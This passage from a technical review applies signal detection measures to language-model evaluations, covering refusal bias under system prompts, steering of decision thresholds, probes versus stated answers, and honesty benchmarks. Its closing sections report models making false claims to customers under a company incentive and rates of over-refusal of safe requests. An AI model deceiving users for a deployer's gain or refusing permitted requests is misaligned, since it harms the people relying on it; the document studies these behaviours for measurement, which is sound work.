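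Sensitivity changed clearly in four of the 27 comparisons, three of them with GPT-5. In the missing-word task, GPT-5's d' differed by 41% between the neutral prompt and the one that produced the lowest c in the table. The differences were 37% and 18% in the other two GPT-5 cases and 13% in the DeepSeek case. Bell curves of different widths could have produced these changes even if the evidence itself stayed the same, and this experiment collected no confidence ratings to check.

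Of the remaining comparisons, four were significant but inconclusive against the bound, and 19 were not significant. Those 19 don't necessarily show that d' stayed the same, because an interval for d' is twice as wide as the matching one for c. For GPT-5 in the speech-or-writing task, the interval for the change in d' between the neutral prompt and the first risky one extends about 0.12 in each direction, so even an observed change of zero would have been inconclusive, despite 10,000 sentences per condition.

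### When the stakes change the belief

A prompt about stakes can also change the probability a model assigns to an event. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Each model first estimated a probability, such as the chance that a certain student would drop out, from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, it was given the same evidence and told how bad each kind of error would be, and then gave a probability and a decision.

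Unnecessary support for the student might carry a penalty of 100 and a missed dropout a penalty of 1,000. By the same reasoning as for abstention, it is then best to step in whenever the probability of dropping out exceeds 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. The penalties should affect only this threshold, but the small models changed their stated probabilities once penalties appeared and made decisions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Because the models' answers vary from run to run, Yamin and colleagues compared the changes in probability with how much the probabilities would have differed by chance. Fine-tuning each model on its own original estimates and the decisions that followed from them made the models much more consistent, including on subjects absent from the training.

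An evaluator who sees only H and F can't always detect this problem. If the stakes add the same amount to the log-odds of every belief, the result looks exactly like a threshold shift. If they distort some beliefs more than others, d' can change as well.

A stated base rate, unlike a penalty for errors, should change the model's belief. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) varies the two separately in a code-review task. The model sees a card with a warning of known reliability. If the warning is 80% reliable and half of cases have a problem, the probability of a problem is 80%. If only 10% of cases have a problem, the same warning implies a probability of about 31%. Making the penalty for wrongly accepting a change 10 or 20 times as large should leave the probability unchanged and lower only the threshold for rejecting the code.

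### System prompts and refusals

Developers seldom give a model explicit costs and more often tell it to be careful or helpful in a system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight families of these prompts. Different families instructed the model to put direct answers first, refuse unsafe requests, ask for clarification, rely on evidence or offer safe alternatives. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level, for a total of 72 prompts. The vaguest refusal prompts included "Be safety-first when responding." The most specific also gave instructions for unclear cases.

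Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They used partial eta squared to measure how much of the variation in c and d' each factor explained. It divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

| Factor | Partial eta squared for c | Partial eta squared for d' |
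|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |

Prompt family explained far more of the variation in c than in d', and the choice of model mattered more than either prompt factor. The average c was 0.30 with refusal prompts and 0.55 with answer-first prompts, and all 13 models had a lower c with refusal prompts. At a d' of 2.4, close to the average, switching from answer-first to refusal prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

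Prompt family did affect d', however, which averaged 2.46 with answer-first prompts and 2.25 with evidence prompts, a difference of more than twice the ±0.1 bound. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. A model that answers an unsafe request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative hasn't refused, so the analysis counts a miss. Prompts that encourage such responses can therefore lower d' even if the model recognises unsafe requests as well as before.

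On average, more specific prompts made the models refuse more readily but hardly improved their ability to distinguish what to refuse. As prompts became more specific, the threshold c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36, while sensitivity d' went from 2.36 to 2.35 and then to 2.41. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.1 for the change in d' between the vaguest and most specific prompts.

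The results for frontier models are much less certain. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests each. Eight of the 28 requests common to all 13 models were unsafe, so each unsafe request accounts for an eighth of the hit rate. The main finding holds without these three models, with prompt family still explaining far more of c (0.360) than of d' (0.063).

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of those tested, classified the responses without seeing the requests. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses. Agreement was better on refusals, with 18 of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals labeled the same way, but six that the rater called safe help were also labeled refusals. All 105 responses came from the frontier models, so nobody has checked the labels for the ten open models that supplied most of the data.

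### A scale with a fixed zero

Gupta and Tanwisuth could compare values of c because the requests stayed the same across prompts. Comparing c across benchmarks doesn't work, as Dong and colleagues point out. Suppose a model's threshold is at 1. On a benchmark whose noise items centre on 0 and signal items on 2, the midpoint is 1 and c is 0. On a benchmark with harder noise items that centre on 1 and signal items that still centre on 2, the midpoint is 1.5 and c is -0.5. The lower c makes the model look readier to say "yes", even though its threshold is still at 1.

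The answer options also affect the threshold, c. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, on the tool-use benchmark When2Call. Its c was -1.15 when it judged whether a tool call was right, and +0.02 when it could choose between calling the tool, asking a question and declining.

Their own benchmark, FlipAct, tries to give every model the same zero. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, then asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The situation has a number v, with 0 as the goal, and the tool moves this number up or down by one to three steps. The evidence score is the distance from the goal before using the tool minus the distance afterward:

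score = |v| - |v + effect of the tool|

The correct answer is "Yes" if the score is above zero. In the following examples, negative numbers mean a person is too cold and positive numbers mean they are too hot.

| Situation | Tool | State before → after | Score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold | Blanket | -1 → 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold | Ice bath | -1 → -3 | -2 | No |
| Very hot | Ice bath | +2 → 0 | +2 | Yes |
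| Very hot | Blanket | +2 → +3 | -1 | No |
| Slightly hot | Ice bath | +1 → -1 | 0 | No |

The first four questions all require knowing what a blanket and an ice bath do. The right choice depends only on the situation, so a model can't do well by always choosing the blanket. Language models labelled the direction and strength of each tool, and the rule computed the answers.

For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "Yes" answers:

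P(Yes) = σ(a × (score - τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion is τ, the point where the curve reaches 50%. A positive τ means the model says "Yes" less often than it should.

The curve was fitted for 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. With reasoning off, 21 models had a well-determined criterion, which was conservative in 18 of them. The median model answered "Yes" to only 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones.

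Within most families, larger models had steeper slopes. In Qwen3, for example, the slope rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size didn't determine the criterion, though. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had crossing points of +2.18 and -1.10.

The slope also predicted d' on three of four other benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.7. The crossing point's correlation with c was close to zero on two of the four benchmarks, weak on a third, and positive on the last mainly because of three models. A fixed zero makes models comparable on FlipAct, but these results don't show that the criterion is a general trait that an evaluator could measure once and apply elsewhere.

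### A high threshold or a liking for "No"

A conservative τ can mean that a model needs strong evidence before it recommends an action, or that it just tends to say "No". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where "No" favors acting. They recoded the answers so that both curves showed how often the model favored acting.

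A preference for the word "No" raises the crossing point in the original wording and lowers it by the same amount in the reversed wording. The true threshold on the evidence is the average of the two crossing points, and the preference for "No" is half the difference between them. This calculation follows the same logic as the one for the excess of yes, but its results are in units of evidence.

| Model | τ, original wording | τ, reversed wordings | Threshold on the evidence | Liking for "No" |
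|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | -3.41 | -0.17 | +3.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | -0.30 |

Qwen3.5-27B appeared to be the most cautious of the three, but nearly all of its apparent caution came from a bias toward answering "No". Gemma-2-27B was conservative about recommending the tool whether that meant answering "Yes" or "No". Of the 16 models tested with both wordings, the three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B showed the same pattern as Qwen3.5-27B, and the other twelve remained conservative after the correction. The scores run only from -3 to +3, so crossing points outside this range indicate direction but not exact size.

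### Direction without size

The main weakness of FlipAct is that models hardly respond to the size of the score. The median share of "Yes" answers among the 21 models was:

| Score | -3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share of actions that models approved of jumps between scores of -1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. Models approved of an action that solved a serious problem about as often as one that solved a slight problem. They approved of actions with a score of 0, such as an ice bath for someone slightly hot, almost as often as they approved of helpful ones.

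A step fits these answers as well as an S-shaped curve does, so the crossing point, τ, isn't the level of evidence at which models switch answers. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, and τ is where the fitted curve would cross 50% if it continued. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign of τ and the order of the models. They also show that τ is almost exactly a linear function of c/d', calculated in the usual way from helpful and harmful actions. The graded scale therefore adds little to c and d'. The models are comparable because they all answer the same balanced questions.

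It isn't clear how much of the flatness comes from the models rather than the test. The questions indicate the size of a problem only through the words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously", and the strength of a tool only through its name. When another language model relabelled the strength of 150 tools, it chose the original label for 67% and a neighboring one for the rest. No people took the test, so we don't know whether they would respond to the size of a problem either.

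### Steering the criterion

Dong and colleagues also tried to move the criterion from inside the model. They trained a probe to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers from its activations, without using the correct answers. They then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model worked on When2Call. Mistral-Small's tool calls rose from 37% to 55% and its c fell from +0.39 to -0.13. Its accuracy fell by three points because the extra calls included more false alarms than hits. Of 16 models, 11 shifted significantly toward calling the tool, but only four passed all the controls, which included comparisons with random directions of the same strength.

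Sensitivity survived steering partly because Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. The experiment therefore shows only that some strengths move the criterion without a large loss of sensitivity.

In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), steering a model toward fear clearly shifted its criterion, but the apparent loss of sensitivity may not be real. The model looks at images of damaged buildings and decides which belong in the category "Red". Steering lowered c from +1.35 to -0.16, and d' fell from 1.52 to 1.03. These values fit a test with 37 Red buildings and 28 others, in which the model flagged 10 Red buildings and none of the others before steering, then 28 Red buildings and 10 others after it. The initial d' then depends heavily on the correction for a false-alarm rate of zero. With a single false alarm before steering, it would have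 been 1.03, the same as afterward.

### Training the shift into the model

Steering has to stay switched on to work. To make the shift permanent, Dong and colleagues trained four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies on half of the FlipAct questions. The other half gave these results:

| Model | Slope, before → after | Crossing point, before → after | Equivalence test for the slope |
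|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → -2.11 | Undecided |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | Within ±0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | Within ±0.12 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | Undecided |

None of the slopes changed significantly, but Mistral-Small's fell by more than a quarter, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that it stayed the same. The bound of ±0.12 is also wide for Gemma-3-12B, at a third of its slope.

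Dong and colleagues found stronger evidence on five other benchmarks, where they could calculate the AUC from answer probabilities. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the change in AUC stayed within an equivalence bound of ±0.02. On QuestBench, one of the five, Qwen3-8B's criterion moved by 1.99 and its d' rose by 0.72, but its AUC fell by 0.01. The slope of its z-ROC was 1.42, so the two underlying distributions had different widths, and the apparent gain in d' came from the shift in criterion.

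On every benchmark scored, the criterion moved toward acting. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too conservative, but it mostly fell or stayed about the same where the model had already been too ready to act.

Much of what the models learned was to favor the word "Yes". Most of the shift changed direction when the questions were reversed so that "Yes" meant not acting. To test whether the models had learned anything else, Dong and colleagues trained two controls to imitate a copy that simply favored the word "Yes". On two benchmarks without a "Yes" option, the models trained on steered copies shifted further than the controls, so they had learned something more general, but the differences in c were below 0.1. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word corrected a model's bias on a particular benchmark as well as steering did in 19 of 20 cases.

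Training on the correct answers changed both the slope and the crossing point. It raised the slope in all four models, from 0.36 to 1.56 in Gemma-3-12B, and brought the crossing point close to zero. Accuracy improved by 17 to 24 points. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks, where training on shuffled answers produced changes similar in size to those from training on the correct answers.

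Reasoning before answering raised the slope significantly only in the four models with at most 4 billion parameters. In several larger ones, it mainly moved the criterion toward acting. Qwen3.5-27B's crossing point fell from +2.67 to +1.57, while its slope stayed about the same. Most of that model's caution was a bias toward answering "No", so reasoning may have weakened that bias without changing how much evidence the model required.

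## When internal evidence and the answer disagree

A model's yes-no answers can be at chance level for three reasons. The threshold may lie so far outside the range of the evidence that every item gets the same answer. The answer may depend on the wrong internal features, although others would separate the true items from the false ones. Or the model may lack the knowledge. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tell these causes apart with two further measurements, the AUC of the answer margin and the AUC of a probe.

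The margin is a weighted sum of the model's final activations, with weights that depend only on the two answer words. A linear probe is also a weighted sum of activations, often from an earlier layer, but a researcher fits its weights to labelled examples. Each set of weights defines a direction in activation space. If the margin's direction differs from the one that separates true from false items, a probe can correctly classify items that the model answers incorrectly.

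| Cause | Answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of a probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold outside the evidence | Chance | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Answer reads the wrong direction | Chance | About 0.5 | High | Reading the activations, or more training |
| Knowledge absent | Chance | Low | Low | Only new knowledge |

### One answer to 1,200 questions

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 600 logical arguments. Each argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with that conclusion made invalid by a single edit, such as negating it or swapping two things it mentioned. The model had to say whether the conclusion followed. It answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right 50% of the time.

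With the log-linear correction, H and F are both 600.5/601, or 0.999, which gives a d' of 0 and a c of -3.1. A model that could separate the conclusions perfectly would get the same values if it answered YES to everything. We also learn little about the model from the -3.1, because it is the lowest c this test can produce. Always answering YES would give a c of -2.3 on a test with 50 items of each kind.

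The margins contained much more information. All were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, but valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. A probe trained on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested on the remaining one reached 0.96.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single new threshold to the margins, again testing it only on structures they had not used for fitting. The new threshold was 2.93, where YES is about 19 times as probable as NO. It raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, close to the 80% expected of an unbiased model with the same AUC (0.89, or a d' of about 1.7). The probe was right 90% of the time, so changing the threshold closed 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's original accuracy and the probe's.

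Finding the new threshold didn't require labels. Subtracting the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, also gave 81%. Estimating the bias from prompts with placeholder text gave just 56%, so the bias toward YES depended on the content.

Someone without access to the logits could detect some of this knowledge by sampling answers instead of always taking the most probable one. Judging by the fitted threshold and the spread of the margins, the model would answer YES in roughly 96% of runs for valid conclusions and 92% for invalid ones, which gives a d' of about 0.4.

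Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mostly by moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, while the AUC of the margin hardly changed (from 0.88 to 0.89), so there is little sign that the examples taught the model any logic. Letting the model reason first raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning must have improved the evidence as well.

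In the larger Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the threshold was close to the right place and the margin's AUC was 0.98, 0.01 below the probe's. The 8-billion model still scored 85% when it answered freely, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the probabilities of YES and NO, with a fitted threshold, raised its score to 94%. An evaluator who saw only the free answers might have concluded that the 8-billion model was worse at logic than the 4-billion model, which scored 93%.

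### A maze with little to find

A diagnosis is useful only if it can also come out negative. Villuri and colleagues therefore described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the true end points of other ants, so it was impossible to tell from the position alone whether it was right. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.50.

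Qwen3-0.6B again said YES every time. For paths of four to six steps, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. The model said YES to everything both where it had good evidence and where it had almost none, so this behavior isn't a sign of concealed knowledge.

For paths of two or three steps, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe. A new threshold would help little, because under the equal-variance model even the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 56% for the margin, compared with about 65% for the probe. The model had worked out little, and most of that did not reach its answer.

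### Why a threshold can't push sensitivity below chance

Some models do worse than chance, and a misplaced threshold can't explain that, because adding the same amount to every margin doesn't change their order. If the AUC is 0.3, the noise items tend to have larger margins than the signal items wherever the threshold lies, and d' = √2 · z(AUC) is -0.74.

The argument works only for a d' calculated from the AUC. If the two curves differ in width, the threshold alone can make a d' calculated from yes-no answers negative. Suppose the noise items centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the signal items centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUC is 0.67, well above chance. But with a threshold at 2, the model answers "signal" for 0.1% of signal items and 2.3% of noise items, so d' is -1.

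Villuri and colleagues found a nearly complete reversal when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, because the model distinguished the two kinds of conclusion but matched them to the wrong letters. Reversing the answers would have given an AUC of 0.97, whereas fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

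### Good probes and inverted answers

Laubrock found weaker reversals in a more natural task, judging whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were chat messages by students, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, each with AI-written counterparts. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions judged the texts. The table shows some of the results, along with results for judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true.

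| Judgment | Median d' of probes | Model | d' of answers, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, chat messages | 1.35 | Gemma 3 12B | -0.36 → -0.81 |
| Authorship, newspaper | 2.66 | Qwen3 8B | -0.36 → -1.01 |
| Authorship, textbooks | 3.70 | Gemma 3 12B | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Truth of negated statements | 4.54 | OLMo 2 7B | +0.80 → +3.10 |
| | 4.54 | Apertus 1.5 8B | -0.88 → +4.54 |
| | 4.54 | OLMo 3 7B | +4.54 → +3.80 |

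A d' of 4.54 is the maximum for the 748 pairs of negated statements and means that all or nearly all pairs were in the right order.

Many of the authorship answers were as saturated as those of Qwen3-0.6B. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. But here the margins did not contain the missing knowledge. For the post-trained Qwen3 8B on newspaper texts, a d' of -1.01 corresponds to an AUC of 0.24, so the margin usually favored "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts. A good probe combined with a poor margin suggests that the answer depends on the wrong internal direction.

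The reversal may occur because a model uses the wrong cues for AI writing, rather than because it recognises AI texts and then gives the opposite answer. In the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs than the human ones. The features that distinguish AI texts also differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper texts and applied them to the chats, the probes tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, with a median d' of -0.46 in the Gemma models. A model that uses the same cues for every kind of text could therefore classify newspaper texts correctly but reverse its answers on chats.

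### What post-training changed

The average drop of 0.34 in the authorship task has a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56, and d' fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version. But individual results depended heavily on the prompt, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three wordings that Laubrock tried.

Adding 16 labelled texts to the prompt reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 model conditions on the chats, so the examples improved discrimination and did not only move the threshold. However, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B stayed below chance.

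Post-training fixed poor answers to negated statements. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, so their thresholds were badly placed. Moving the thresholds would not have been enough, because Apertus ranked the statements wrongly and OLMo 2 ranked them much less well than its probe did. Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models it ranked them backwards, as if it detected whether the city and the country matched, regardless of the negation. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the first stage of post-training, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

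Post-training hardly changed most models' judgments of statements about diverse facts. The base version of OLMo 2 had a d' of 1.79 for its answers and 2.15 for its probe, so there was little unused knowledge for post-training to bring out.

To find where the change occurred, Laubrock copied activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version while both processed the same prompt. For the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d' of +0.43 and the fine-tuned version had a d' of -0.04. At layer 16 of 32, copying the activations for the text changed almost nothing. Copying those for the words after it, which included the question, raised the fine-tuned model to +0.41 and lowered the base model to -0.42. So by the middle of the network, the difference lay in what the model did with the text when it reached the question.

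Post-training sometimes changes how the model represents the text, though. In OLMo 2, copying the post-trained model's layer 12 activations for the negated statement into the base model produced up to 82% of the repair, with the rest of the base model unchanged.

To test directly whether training data can set the direction of an answer, Laubrock also fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts, with either correct or random labels.

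| Texts | d' after correct labels | d' after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | -0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | -0.58 | -0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correctly labeled news made the model's judgments of chats worse than chance, although a probe could still separate the chats with a d' of 1.32. Laubrock tested whether the model now judged chats by the features that identify AI news. A probe fitted to news in the base model predicted the fine-tuned model's margins on individual chats with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after fine-tuning on random labels.

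This shows that a small amount of training can determine what an answer follows, but not that the developers' own post-training did so. Some indirect evidence that it did comes from Laubrock's search of the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2, which found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false but none to judge whether a text was AI-written. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, however, post-training didn't cause the problem, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES to nearly everything.

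### Asking about causes in four ways

If an answer word causes the problem, changing it should help. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested this with questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 of these questions, nine post-trained models gave the correct yes-no answer 35% to 53% of the time. Probes on the same models were right at least 97% of the time.

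They then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about the same 80 situations in four forms, each with a different pair of answers: Yes or No, True or False, their Chinese equivalents, and the letters A and B for "Yes, it causes it" and "No, it doesn't". Accuracy ranged from 19% to 38%, so changing the answer labels did not fix the problem.

However, the correct answer was always affirmative, so these percentages are only hit rates, which can't separate sensitivity from bias. The original test is more informative because 47.5% of its correct answers were "yes" and the rest were "no". From the published figures, this model had a hit rate (H) of about 0.71 and a false-alarm rate (F) of about 0.69, which gives a d' of 0.06. Its threshold was well within the range of the evidence, so a misplaced threshold can't explain those answers.

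One change of format did make a large difference. When the model had to choose between the two possible directions of cause and effect, it was right 99% to 100% of the time. The correct direction was always option A, so a bias toward A could have produced this result. Such a bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same model chose A only 38% of the time when A stood for "Yes, it causes it". Still, a fair test would have made the correct direction option B in half of the questions.

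The probe's 97% score is also doubtful evidence of causal knowledge. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label the probe learned was partly tied to the format of the question. On a stricter set they built with six kinds of causal situation, both the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's yes-no answers were right every time, so there was no gap between them. When they trained a probe on one wording of the original questions and applied it to other wordings, it was right only 67% of the time on average.

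### Does the model use what a probe reads?

A probe might succeed by learning something that plays no part in the model's answers. It also has an unfair advantage because it learns from labelled examples, while the model usually answers without any. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes were more accurate than the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. But when they trained GPT2-XL itself on questions with correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe on two of three datasets. In most disagreements between probe and answer, at least one of them was uncertain. The cases closest to a deliberate falsehood, where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, were common on only one dataset.

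Several controls check what a probe has learned:

| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Whether the probe can succeed by memorising | AUC of 0.50 in Laubrock's study; 64% to 69% accuracy in Ding and Zhang's |
| Remove the premises | Whether the conclusion gives itself away | AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.82 in Villuri and colleagues' logic task |
| Use word counts instead of activations | Whether the text alone is enough | As good as the probes in Laubrock's authorship task |

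Without the premises, the probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, so much of its success in the logic task came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. Villuri and colleagues report this check only for the probe, so the margin's AUC of 0.89 may also partly reflect plausibility. The best evidence of actual logic comes from invalid conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, where the probe's AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. In Laubrock's task, word counts also succeeded, so the probes may show only that the activations preserve a text's wording, not that the model has judged who wrote it.

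Even a probe that passes all these controls may detect something the model doesn't use. The direct test is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer falsely. The researchers split the activations into thousands of features, then ranked them by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's True-False margin. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

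Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. So the model used part of what the probe read. But of the 90 answers that changed in a set of 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False". A threshold shift would produce the same pattern, so the experiment shows that these features influence the answers, but not that they help the model tell true from false.

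Other studies found even less connection between internal evidence and the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the planted errors with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model configurations, but they predicted whether the final answer would be wrong no better than chance (AUC 0.47 to 0.53). In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), removing a probe's direction from Minerva-7B changed its output in only three cases, no more than removing an unrelated direction did.

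Ding and Zhang also tried to show that the model uses the causal information. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly and replaced its final activations with those from similar questions it had answered correctly. This produced the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 31% for activations from random questions. But they made the replacement after the last layer, just before the model computes its answer, so the model gave the other question's answer. Changing only the component along the causal direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

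Open questions raise the same problem. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied cases in which a model gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong birthplace, even though they could detect the first token of the right one in its middle layers. They strengthened the final activations' support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. In most of the models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of cases, but most of the complete answers were still wrong. Detecting the first token in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model could have given the whole answer.

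These doubts don't affect the three diagnoses equally. The finding that Qwen3-0.6B had a misplaced threshold hardly depends on a probe, because the margin determines the model's answer. When the probe is good but the margin is poor, as in Laubrock's authorship task, showing that the model has unused knowledge requires evidence from interventions or from training experiments like Laubrock's.

A diagnosis of absent knowledge can be wrong because a probe can miss information that is there. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against treating a failed probe as evidence that the activations lack the information. In the Minerva-7B study, a linear probe found the correct word for 14 of 29 wrong answers, while another method of reading the same layers found it for 25. The probe's AUC of 0.58 on the longer maze paths therefore shows only that a linear probe could recover very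 little, and a better method might recover more.

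## Honesty: shifted, lost and inverted answers

Testing a model's honesty requires evidence of what it holds to be true, separate from the answer being tested. This evidence can come from a probe, or from asking the model the same question when it has no reason to give a false answer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses such neutral questions to establish what a model believes. It measures honesty by comparing that belief with what the model states under pressure, and accuracy by comparing it with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (-0.60), so an accuracy score would have been a poor guide to honesty.

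### The same H and F from honest and dishonest models

Suppose a model with no reason to lie accepts 80 of 100 true statements and 20 of 100 false ones. If it starts to lie, its answers can look just like those of an honest model with a different problem:

| H | F | d' | c | Honest model | Dishonest model (0.80 and 0.20 when asked neutrally) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Knows nothing and guesses | Reverses half of its answers at random |
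| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | -0.77 | Has a low threshold | Affirms half of what it would reject |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | +0.77 | Has a high threshold | Denies half of what it would accept |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | -1.68 | 0 | Mixes up the answer labels | Reverses every answer |

The middle rows have the same values as models A and B from the first section. Each could be an honest model with a badly placed threshold or a dishonest model that knows more than its d' indicates. H and F alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

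Neutral questions can distinguish an ignorant model from a lying model that has the same scores under other conditions. The ignorant model is right about half of the time under neutral conditions too, while the lying model is right 80% of the time and contradicts half of its own answers.

Thresholds are harder to account for, because a prompt that gives a model a reason to lie may also make it more cautious. Checking which answers changed can help distinguish lying from caution. As the threshold rises, the model first stops accepting the statements for which it has the weakest evidence. A model that lies by denying half of the statements it would otherwise accept, regardless of the evidence, also denies some it had been sure of.

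Even a clear contradiction doesn't prove intent. The model may be playing a role that it expects the user to recognise as fiction, or it may have reversed its answers by mistake, as the Qwen3 model did when it matched conclusions to the wrong letters. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying, but they build it into their scenarios, such as writing a misleading press statement, rather than checking for it separately.

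### Asking for belief and assertion separately

Ren and colleagues use open questions for both measurements. They ask the model about a fact three times without pressure, add two indirect questions if the fact has only two possible values, and treat inconsistent answers as a lack of belief. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Another language model then works out which value each reply asserts. The main honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. Evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

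*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a more recent benchmark that combines a yes-no check with an open dialogue. The model works as a customer-service agent. Before each conversation, it reads the company's policy and the customer's record and answers a yes-no question about whether the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund. The customer is entitled in 64 cases and not in 48, so this check provides both H and F. The model, with a private note that the company wants to avoid paying, then talks with a simulated customer for up to ten turns. The deception rate is calculated only from cases where the customer is entitled and the model has recognised this.

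The table shows five of the 18 models. The last three columns give the share of conversations with a false claim, averaged over customers with low, medium and high initial trust.

| Model | H | F | No incentive | Incentive | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1% | 13% | 87% |
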